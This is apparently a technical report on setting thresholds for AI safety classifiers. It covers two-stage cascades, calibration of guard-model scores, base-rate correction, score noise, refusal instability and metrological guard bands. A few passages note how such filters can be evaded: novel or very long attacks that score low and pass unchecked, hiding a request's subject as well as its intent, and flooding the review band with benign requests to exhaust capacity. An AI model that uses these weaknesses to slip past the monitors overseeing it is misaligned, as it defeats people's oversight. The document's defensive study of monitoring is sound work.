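The calculations so far also assume that the second check is as accurate in the middle band as elsewhere. This is optimistic, since texts that are hard for one classifier to classify may also be hard for another. With a band from 1.36 to 3.09 and the fallible check described above, the total cost in the running example is about 12,600. If the check instead clears 40% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of benign ones within the band, the total rises to about 30,600, and most of the advantage over a single threshold disappears.

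How much the errors overlap depends on how different the classifiers are. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked these exchanges less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two language models, even though the probe used much less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. The stages also shared training data, and the probe learned from labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier, which could make them miss the same attacks.

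Having the two stages check for different things may reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of an OpenAI filter only checks whether the content is about biology, and the second assesses whether it is harmful. An attacker then has to hide the subject as well as the intent. The drawback is that all ordinary biology questions go to the second stage.

New kinds of attack are a more serious problem. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where similar examples could belong to either class, from novelty, where the classifier has seen little or no similar data. A middle band is designed for ambiguity. A novel attack may score very low, in which case the filter lets it through unchecked. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A band would have helped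 only with the missed attacks that scored above its lower edge. Checking a small random sample of items below the band would at least let the operator find out that such attacks exist.

### Reviewers and capacity

Human reviewers are noisy too, as the disagreements over FlexGuard's severity labels showed. The band from 1.36 to 3.09 contains about 86,700 benign exchanges a day and 49 harmful ones, so a reviewer would see a harmful exchange only about once in 1,800 items and would find it hard to stay attentive. A person also can't usually review a chat message before the user expects an answer, so human review is better suited to decisions about accounts or published posts.

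Capacity limits how wide the band can be, even when the check is automatic. If the operator can run only 20,000 second checks a day and keeps the upper threshold at 3.03, the lower one has to rise from 1.00 to about 2.03. About 17 harmful exchanges a day then pass without a second check, instead of 2. An attacker could make this worse by flooding the service with harmless requests designed to score in the band, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to answer or refuse requests that exceed the capacity.

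A team that can review 1,000 exchanges a day could not review everything between the thresholds of 1.36 and 3.09 without help. If the fallible check examines those exchanges first, it flags about 870 benign ones and 44 harmful ones, few enough for the team to review. About one in 21 of the exchanges the team sees would then be harmful.

### The running example under every rule

The next table applies all the rules to the same traffic, assuming that every flag leads to a refusal. For the written severity level, "harmful" means at or above the level, and the threshold is the one with the highest F1 on a sample that is half harmful. The second check clears 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of benign ones, regardless of their scores. The last column counts a miss as 1,000 false positives and a check as 0.01 false positives. It therefore favours the cost rule over the caps, and an operator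 with a different cost ratio would get a different order.

The rows with a second check also use a better source of information than the rows without one, so one row applies the second check to all traffic for a fairer comparison. Its total is 30,000, so both cascades and the cost-based band do better than either classifier alone if the two classifiers' errors are independent. In the row for the weaker model, another 33 harmful exchanges get the weaker answer.

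| Rule | Threshold or band | Benign items checked or given a weaker answer | Benign items refused | Harmful items refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs: a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives | 2.27 | 0 | 11,700 | 77 | 34,900 |
| Cap: false positives at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 0 | 1,000 | 46 | 54,600 |
| Same cap, corrected for a sample of 10,000 | 3.31 | 0 | 470 | 38 | 62,600 |
| Cap: misses at most 5% | 1.36 | 0 | 87,700 | 95 | 92,700 |
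| Written severity level, highest F1 | 1.45 | 0 | 73,500 | 94 | 79,600 |
| Second check on all traffic | – | 999,900 | 10,000 | 90 | 30,000 |
| Escalation only, no upper threshold | 1.36 and above | 87,700 | 880 | 86 | 16,300 |
| Cascade with both caps as edges | 1.36 to 3.09 | 86,700 | 1,900 | 90 | 12,600 |
| Cascade with edges set by costs | 1.00 to 3.03 | 157,700 | 2,800 | 93 | 11,500 |
| Weaker model in the band, no second check | 1.57 to 2.77 | 54,900 | 2,800 | 59 | 22,600 |

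## Whether scores can be read as probabilities

The cost rule requires knowing the probability of harm that a score represents, while capping an error rate requires only a good ranking. Guard models are badly calibrated in most published tests.

### When calibration changes a decision

In the running example, Bayes' theorem gives the exact probability of harm for each score. The log-odds of harm are 3s − 13.7, where s is the score, so a score of 2.27 means a 0.1% probability of harm and a score of 3.09 means 1.2%. Replacing every score with its probability keeps the exchanges in the same order. As Pollanen's proof implies, a threshold of 0.1% therefore flags exactly the exchanges that a threshold of 2.27 flagged before.

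Methods that count errors on labelled examples, such as the order-statistic method and the Gemini weighting, don't need calibrated scores. Calibration matters when the operator calculates the threshold from costs, especially if the costs vary from item to item, or moves a threshold from one model to another. A threshold of 0.9 that suits one guard model may be far too low for its replacement if the new model gives higher scores to the same text.

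Even a cap on false positives requires scores with enough distinct values. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict were 0 or 1. No rescaling can separate items that share a score. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its usual detection rate. Na was comparing the guard with his own competing model, but *Reasoning's Razor* reports a similar loss.

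### Measuring calibration

The standard measures compare a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its verdict, so a score of 0.1 for "unsafe" counts as 90% confidence in "safe". A reliability diagram groups test items by confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each group. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

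The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of items in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of items in group b and N is the total. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 items.

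| Items | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 200 | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.7 × 10, or 10.1 points. This classifier is overconfident, since its accuracy is lower than its confidence in every group.

ECE can miss errors that affect a threshold. Suppose half the items with 90% confidence are "unsafe" verdicts, of which 80% are correct, and the other half are "safe" verdicts, all correct. Accuracy in the group is 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, even though items scored 0.9 are unsafe 80% of the time and items scored 0.1 are never unsafe. A classifier with a low ECE can still be useless. In the running example, a classifier that gave every exchange a 0.01% chance of being harmful would have an ECE of zero and detect nothing.

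Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. A benign item with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.9999 adds 9.2. Scoring every item 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.69.

### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct the scores. The developer divides the log-odds of each score by a number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on labelled examples. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, which corrects all three groups in the table above. Confidence of 98% is odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 88%. The other two groups move from 80% to 67% and from 60% to 55%.

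*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best temperature is usually above 1 because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their image experiments, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse.

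Platt scaling adds a second number, b, and replaces the log-odds z with a·z + b, so it can shift all the scores up or down as well as spread or compress them. It also works on scores that were never probabilities. With enough labelled traffic, fitting it to the raw scores in the running example would give a = 3 and b = −13.7.

Isotonic regression requires only that the probability never decreases as the score rises. It fits a step function to the labelled examples. Every item on the same step gets the same probability, so the operator can no longer put a threshold between those items. The function has at most one more step than there are harmful examples, so 20 harmful examples give at most 21 steps.

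Contextual calibration requires no labelled data. The developer gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. The method then divides each verdict's probability for a message by that verdict's probability for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This assumes that an empty message should be 50% likely to be harmful. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% for a space, which is surely more sensible. Because of that answer, the method multiplies WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a score of 1% to 67%.

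### Correcting for the base rate

A repaired score is still tied to the mixture of items that the developer used for the repair. With t as the share of harmful items in that data and r as the base rate in live traffic, Elkan's conversion formula amounts to

live odds = score odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [t / (1 − t)]

If half of the calibration items were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If 1 in 10,000 live exchanges is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.0009. The next table gives the live probability for other scores and base rates.

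| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Temperature scaling can't correct scores for the base rate because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that score should become 0.01%. The operator has to subtract 9.2 from the log-odds, which Platt scaling can do through its intercept, b. The same subtraction applies to the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, because the paper converts the model's score, a difference of log-probabilities, into a probability by assuming that harmful and benign items are equally common.

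The corrected probabilities may still be wrong if the benign items in the calibration data are harder than those in live traffic, because the formula corrects only for the proportions of harmful and benign items.

### Errors that a low average hides

At low base rates, small errors at the top of the scale have large effects. If only 99% of items scored 0.999 are harmful in a dataset that is half harmful, the score is off by less than one percentage point. But in the running example, the probability that such an item is harmful in live traffic is then 1% instead of 9%.

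Calibration error averaged over live traffic can completely hide miscalibration near the threshold, because nearly all items score far below it. Suppose the classifier in the running example gives correct probabilities for exchanges that score below 1.5, but odds ten times too high for those above. The ECE, calculated on the probability of harm, is less than 0.1 points, which would look excellent. But an operator who sets the threshold at a probability of 0.1% would flag about 66,800 benign exchanges a day, instead of the 11,700 they would flag if the probabilities were correct.

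*Safety Reconstructed* gives a real example of an average hiding confident mistakes. Across seven test sets, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE (12.6% and 12.7%), but their log losses were 0.50 and 1.69. Llama Guard 4's log loss was much worse than if it had scored every item 0.5, presumably because some of its wrong verdicts were extremely confident. An operator calculating a threshold near the top of Llama Guard 4's scale would learn little from the ECE.

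### What tests of guard models found in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* was an early systematic test, covering nine guard models and twelve public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence, but MD-Judge and two models from Nvidia were not clearly overconfident.

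Calibration was usually worse on prompts that contained jailbreaks than on the resulting answers. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 46.2% on the prompts and 20.8% on the answers, and WildGuard had 34.9% and 13.1%. The researchers thought that jailbreaks shift prompts further from the training data than they shift answers. Overconfidence can't fully explain WildGuard's ECE on the prompts. Its reported F1 on them was 92.8%, which means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Unless one of the figures is mistaken, WildGuard must often have been right with low confidence.

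ECE also depended on which model wrote the answers. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar. These groups had only 33 to 69 answers each, and small samples inflate ECE, so part of the range is probably due to chance.

The repairs helped less than the standard account of temperature scaling would suggest. The researchers fitted each temperature on one set of 450 prompts and used it everywhere. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. MD-Judge got worse, rising from 11.4% to 14.5% on responses. (How well calibration carries over to new data is a separate question.)

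The paper recommends contextual calibration for prompts when no labelled data are available, but this advice seems weak for a service with mostly benign traffic. Two of the seven prompt sets contained only harmful prompts, where any method that raises the probability of "unsafe" will look good. For Llama Guard 2, contextual calibration halved the ECE on one of these sets, from 30.3% to 14.8%. On OpenAI's moderation set, where about two-thirds of the prompts are benign, it nearly tripled the ECE, from 13.7% to 39.4%. The average over all seven sets improved slightly, from 22.9% to 20.0%, but this depended on how many harmful prompts the researchers happened to include.

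### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a more recent benchmark, takes about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and reduces every task to a choice between flagging and not flagging. The models chose between two lettered options, and the relative probabilities of the letters gave the score. Hu tested six general-purpose open models this way and compared them with four guard models on the same items from six of the benchmarks.

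The table gives the results for the general-purpose models at the default threshold of 0.5. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of the items and measured the final ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE on benign items | ECE on harmful items | Temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.9 | 3.8% |
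| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 7.3% | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 32.2% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 31.0% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 73.0% | 3.0% | 9.0 | 11.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. OLMo's overall ECE is nearly the lowest in the table, so someone choosing a model by ECE could easily pick the one that misses the most harm. The separate figures for benign and harmful items show where each model's confidence is misplaced.

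All six models are overconfident, by different amounts. Based on Hu's fitted temperatures, a score of 0.99 corresponds to about an 85% probability of harm for OLMo and about 62% for Llama, even on data where half the examples are harmful. A threshold copied from one model to the other would therefore correspond to a very different probability.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, much more than in the 2024 study, probably because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same benchmarks. It didn't change any verdicts, since each score stays on the same side of 0.5. Llama therefore still flagged 85% of benign items, and its ECE was still 11.8% after scaling. Its temperature of 9 pushes nearly all of its scores towards 0.5, which is appropriate for a model that is wrong 46% of the time. Platt scaling might do better, since it could lower all of Llama's scores,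 but raising the threshold would have the same effect on its verdicts. Hu's conclusion that the choice of model determines the balance between the two errors is therefore true only if the operator keeps the default threshold.

The default threshold would be a poor choice in the running example. Hu calculates that OLMo's errors do the least total harm of the six models' when harmful content is rare. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, OLMo's errors at the benchmark error rates would be as bad as about 152,000 false positives a day, while flagging nothing would be as bad as 100,000. False positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic than on these benchmarks.

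Hu writes that a deployment can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. This works if the held-out data have the same base rate as live traffic, but half of the benchmark's examples are harmful, so an operator who uses its temperatures still has to apply the base-rate correction. Applying that correction without the temperature also raises the total cost. Suppose the scores in the running example needed a temperature of 6, which is typical of Hu's results. Without it, the cost rule would flag about 51,800 benign exchanges a day instead of 11,700, and the total cost would rise from 34,900 to about 60,300.

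The guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose ones, with ECEs between 8% and 18%. They flagged 4–19% of benign items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. The two with the lowest ECEs, WildGuard and Aegis, had each trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* found a similar range of ECEs for twelve guard models, from 9.5% to 26%, and 8.8% for its own model.

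Asking a model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 gave a lower ECE than the letter probabilities for all six general-purpose models. OLMo's ECE fell from 12.7% to 4.0%. But ten values are too few to separate 0.99 from 0.9999, and the stated confidence was worse at identifying which verdicts were wrong. Stated confidence is mainly useful when token probabilities are unavailable, as with GPT-5.4-mini in Hu's tests.

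A guard model can be well calibrated, at least on familiar data. Na's own guard model, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. When Na had the model check answers sentence by sentence and stop each answer at the first score of at least 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. A filter that acts on the highest of many scores gives each answer several chances to trigger it, so the operator has to calibrate that highest score separately.

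### Labelling traffic near the threshold

An operator can find out what a score of 0.91 means on its own service by having people label a sample of live exchanges that score close to the proposed threshold. No benchmark can show this. Selecting by score doesn't distort the result, because the operator wants to know how often exchanges with that score are harmful. The sample needs to be drawn from all exchanges in that score range, including those the filter let through.

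In the running example, about 6,070 exchanges a day score within 0.1 of the 2.27 threshold, and about six of them are harmful. Three days' worth is about 18,200 exchanges, and labelling them would typically turn up 18 harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm would then run from about 0.06% to 0.16%, around a true value of 0.1%. That is precise enough, because a factor-of-two error in either the probability or the cost ratio raises the total cost by only 6–8%. FlexBench's annotators labelled 90 items an hour, and at that rate the work would take about 200 hours. Getting as many exchanges near the threshold from a random sample of all traffic would require labelling three million.

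Labelling mistakes could ruin the estimate. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of benign exchanges as harmful, they will report that 1.1% of the sample is harmful when only 0.1% is, and the operator will set the threshold far too low. A second, more careful review of everything marked harmful would cover only about 200 exchanges and remove most of these errors.

An operator who labels a sample of exchanges scored near the threshold doesn't have to calibrate the whole scale. The threshold is too high if the share of harmful exchanges in the sample is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), and too low if the share is below it. The operator can then move the threshold and label another sample near the new one.

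## How noise makes decisions near the threshold unstable

Even a well-placed threshold gives inconsistent decisions if the same exchange gets a different score each time the filter runs. The inconsistency depends on how large the noise is and how many exchanges score near the threshold. Noise also changes the error rates, and it raises the false positive rate by the largest factor when false positives are rare.

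### A model of a noisy score

Suppose each exchange has an underlying score m, the average it would get over many runs, and that a single run gives

observed score = m + noise

where the noise is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ. If the threshold is τ, the chance that the filter flags the exchange is

P = Φ((m − τ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), because either run can be the one that flags.

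If an exchange has an underlying score 0.05 below the threshold and the noise has σ = 0.1, the filter flags it 31% of the time, and two runs disagree 43% of the time. The next table shows how quickly this instability decreases as the underlying score moves away from the threshold.

| Distance below the threshold | Chance of a flag | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 43% |
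| 1σ | 16% | 27% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3σ | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The value of σ depends on which step the operator repeats. Running a guard model again on the same text usually changes the score very little if the score comes from token probabilities. If the user sends the same request again and the AI model writes a new answer, an output classifier scores different text, and σ can be much larger. Retraining the classifier can also change the scores, as Kramár and colleagues saw with their 100 probes. To estimate σ in any of these cases, the operator can score a sample of exchanges twice and divide the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores by √2.

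### How often two runs disagree

Two runs disagree about an exchange exactly when the threshold falls between its two scores. This gives a simple formula for all traffic:

1. The gap between the two scores is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation √2·σ. Its average is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.
2. Let f be the density of underlying scores at the threshold, meaning the share of traffic per unit of score. If the density is nearly constant there, a gap of width g contains the threshold for a share f·g of the traffic.
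3. Averaging over all gaps gives a disagreement rate of about 1.13 × σ × f.

In the running example, we now treat the scores used so far as underlying scores and add noise with σ = 0.1. At a threshold of 3.09, the density is about 3,370 benign exchanges per unit of score, so the formula predicts that two runs over the same day's traffic will disagree on 380 benign exchanges. An exact calculation gives about 390.

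The approximation holds when the density changes little within about 2σ of the threshold. It fails for larger noise in the tail of a distribution, where the density falls steeply. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1,900 disagreements, but the true number is about 3,900. An operator who can score a sample twice should count the disagreements directly.

### Why noise multiplies rare false positives

If benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. This wider spread puts more benign exchanges above the threshold. With a threshold of 3.09, the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.29%.

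| Noise σ | False positive rate | Benign items flagged per day | Harmful items caught | Benign items on which two runs disagree | Benign flags that a second run repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,050 | 46 | 390 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.14% | 1,360 | 47 | 1,170 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.29% | 2,860 | 47 | 3,900 | 31% |

Noise pushes scores up and down equally often, but far more benign exchanges lie just below the threshold than just above it. With σ = 0.5, noise lifts about 2,200 benign exchanges over the threshold and drops only about 320 below it. The harmful scores centre on 3, so about as many harmful exchanges cross the threshold upward as downward, and the number caught barely changes. Precision therefore falls from 4.4% to 1.6%.

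Noise increases the false positive rate by a larger factor at higher thresholds, where filters flag less benign traffic. The same noise multiplies the rate by 1.2 at a threshold of 1.0, by 1.8 at 2.27 and by 5.5 at 4.0.

The total number of flags can be stable while individual decisions change. With σ = 0.5, the number of benign flags on a given set of traffic would stay within about 90 of 2,860 in most runs, yet a second run would repeat fewer than a third of the flags. Average error rates can therefore be stable, as Hu found across random seeds in Safety-Flag, even when many individual users are treated arbitrarily.

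An operator who sets the threshold on scores with the same noise as live scores has already allowed for the extra false positives. Here, the order-statistic method would give a threshold of about 3.46 instead of 3.09, and the false positive rate would stay at 0.1%. The rate can exceed 0.1% if the operator sets the threshold on less noisy scores, such as those from fixed test answers, and then uses it on answers that the model writes afresh each time.

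Moving the threshold recovers little of the accuracy lost to noise. If each miss counts as much as 1,000 false positives, noise of 0.5 raises the weighted error total at a threshold of 2.27 from 34,900 to about 46,900. Moving the threshold to 2.46, the best value for the noisy scores, lowers the total only to about 45,300.

### Noise and the quality of the selected group

A cap on false positives keeps the share of flagged items roughly constant, whereas a written severity level keeps the threshold constant. Noise affects the two cases differently. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) analyses this difference for selection in general, such as a college admitting applicants whose test scores exceed a cutoff. In its model, the evaluator sees each candidate's true value plus an error. The paper scales this error up or down while keeping everything else the same.

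If the evaluator always selects the same share of candidates, reducing the noise cannot lower the proportion of selected candidates who meet any given quality standard. This holds for any distribution of values and errors, even if the two are correlated. Similarly, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the filter in the running example catches 46 harmful exchanges a day without noise and 34 with noise of 0.5.

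At a fixed threshold, the average quality of the selected group can improve as noise increases, even though the decisions get worse. Lu and Smits measure the loss from noise by weighting each wrong inclusion or exclusion by the distance between the candidate's true value and the threshold. This loss never falls as noise grows, because scaling up an estimation error never corrects a wrong decision and may cause new ones. But noise may also exclude candidates who barely qualify and are below the group's average. Excluding them raises that average and adds little to the loss.

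When values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the average can rise only if the noise-free rule would select more than about 80% of candidates. In that case, it rises with noise until the selection rate drops to about 80%, then falls. If errors tend to be larger for better candidates, the average can rise if the noise-free rule would select more than 50%.

Lu and Smits don't discuss safety filters, so applying their result to the items a filter lets through is an inference. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% "selects" the other 99.9% of benign exchanges, well above 80%. If the underlying score measures harmfulness, a lower average is better. In the running example with the threshold at 3.09, noise of 0.5 lowers the average underlying score of the benign exchanges that pass only slightly, from −0.003 to −0.008, while nearly tripling false refusals. The average would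 continue to improve until σ reached about 3.5, when the filter would be refusing a fifth of all benign traffic. By then, the share of harmful exchanges among those that pass would have risen from 54 to 64 per million.

An operator who monitors the average harmfulness of delivered answers could therefore mistake a noisier classifier for a safer one. Comparing two classifiers at the same flag rate avoids this mistake.

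Lu and Smits also show that noise alone can create differences between groups. In their example, two groups benefit equally from a treatment on average, but one judges its own benefit less accurately, so the average gain among people who choose treatment differs between the groups. A filter could treat two languages unequally in the same way. If benign exchanges in both have the same underlying scores, but noise is 0.5 in one and negligible in the other, a filter with a shared threshold of 3.09 refuses benign users of the noisier language almost three times as often. Separate thresholds could equalise the false positive rates, but the filter would then miss more harm in the noisier language.

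### How often models change their minds about refusing

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how consistently language models refuse harmful requests. It measured the models' own refusals rather than the decisions of a separate filter, so it gives no value of σ for a guard model. It does show how unstable yes-or-no safety decisions can be when the request stays the same.

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the five answers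 at the same temperature did not all get the same label.

| Sampling temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Labels changed for 5–12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 12–24% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests, and Llama for 73.4%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change which token is most probable.

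Some of the instability comes from the judge. Larsen measured this by looking at requests where all five answers were identical, so any change of label had to come from the judge. The labels still differed for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5 and for 1 of 643 with Llama. The judge alone therefore caused the changes in at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 requests whose labels changed at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, since a judge equally inconsistent on all 876 requests would change the labels of about 51 on its own.

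This check of the judge is the part of the experiment closest to a safety filter, because the judge is a language model classifying text. Across all temperatures, it labeled the two answers differently in 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers and 0.4% of pairs of identical Llama answers. But Larsen ran the judge at its default sampling temperature of 1, so some of this noise would disappear if the operator read the score from the token probabilities instead.

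The three-way labels also make a yes-or-no decision look less stable than it is. Across all 20 answers, the label changed for 24.9% of requests on average. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. Most unstable requests were ones where the right answer is unclear. In an exploratory breakdown, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the noise model, in which only borderline items change, although a refusal has no visible score that would confirm it.

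### Averaging several runs

An operator can score an item n times and compare the average with the threshold. If the runs are independent, this reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n, and the overall disagreement rate falls in roughly the same proportion. With σ = 0.1, the exchange 0.05 below the threshold is flagged 31% of the time using one run, 16% using the average of four runs, and 2.3% using the average of 16.

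Some items always remain close enough to the threshold for their decisions to be unstable. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) studies factories that approve a production process if a quality index reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. The index is usually estimated from 20–50 parts. The paper proves that the range of true values with unstable decisions narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of parts measured. But a process whose true value is exactly 1.33 still passes about half the time, however many parts the factory measures.

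Sampling more answers per request to test for refusal gives similarly diminishing returns. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared small samples of answers with the majority label of all 20. A single answer matched the majority for 92.5% of requests, three answers for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the small samples come from the same 20 answers.

With noise of 0.5, averaging four runs on every exchange reduces the total cost of errors in the running example from 46,900 to about 37,800 at the 2.27 threshold. But if each extra run costs as much as 0.01 false positives, three more runs on all traffic cost 30,000, far more than the roughly 9,100 they save. Rerunning only exchanges whose first score is within 1.0 of the threshold would cost about 3,800 and keep nearly all the benefit. These exchanges form a middle band in which the further check is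 a rerun of the same classifier.

Averaging repeated runs can't remove an error that every run shares. If a classifier returns exactly the same score each time, rerunning it doesn't help, even if a slightly reworded request would get a different score. Averaging several separately trained probes could remove some of the variation due to training, and this is more practical than averaging guard models because probes take less compute to run.

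### Guard bands

Inspectors who test products with imperfect instruments face the same problem. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It separates the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value. If the two limits coincide, an item measured right at the limit has up to a 50% chance of getting the wrong decision. Inspectors can deliberately set the limits apart, and the distance between them is called a guard band.

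The direction depends on which error the inspector wants to avoid. To avoid accepting bad items, the inspector makes the limit on measured values stricter than the limit on true values. A common margin is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is bad at or below 2.3%. To avoid punishing people wrongly, the inspector allows a margin beyond the limit. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for measured speeds of 107 km/h or more.

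A guard band reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an OIML example, a ball-bearing manufacturer wants at most 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection, so it tightens its limit on wobble from 2 to 1.7 micrometres. By the guide's formula, about 7.5% of all bearings produced are then good ones that are rejected. (The guide's text describes this as 75 of every 1,000 rejected bearings, but the formula counts all bearings. About two-thirds of the rejected ones are good.) More precise measurement reduces both errors. In another of the guide's examples, an instrument five times as precise cuts wrong acceptances from 0.1% to 0.04% and wrong rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%.

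The same trade-off applies to a filter. In the running example, the noise σ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.09, so a guard band of 2σ moves the threshold by 1.0. Raising it to 4.09 cuts benign flags from 2,860 a day to about 130, but the filter catches 16 harmful exchanges instead of 47. Lowering it to 2.09 catches 79 harmful exchanges but flags about 30,800 benign ones a day.

The guarantee of 2.3% also fails when most items are well below the threshold, because the measured value is then no longer the best estimate of the true one. In the running example, an observed score of 4.09 more often comes from a lower underlying score plus upward noise, because lower underlying scores are much more common. The chance that the underlying score is below 3.09 is about one in three. Reducing that chance to 2.3% would require a guard band of almost 2 instead of 1. Even then, the operator would know that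 the underlying score is high but not whether the exchange is harmful.

Guard bands make most sense when the limit has a meaning of its own, as a speed limit does. A written severity level is a reasonable equivalent. If moderate harm starts at 40 on FlexGuard's scale and σ is 3 points, an operator who wants clear evidence before refusing could set the threshold at 46. A threshold chosen from measured error rates already includes the effect of noise, so adding a guard band would count the noise twice. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that inspection standards take the limit as given, whereas developers often derive a classifier's threshold from data, which adds an uncertainty that the standards don't cover.

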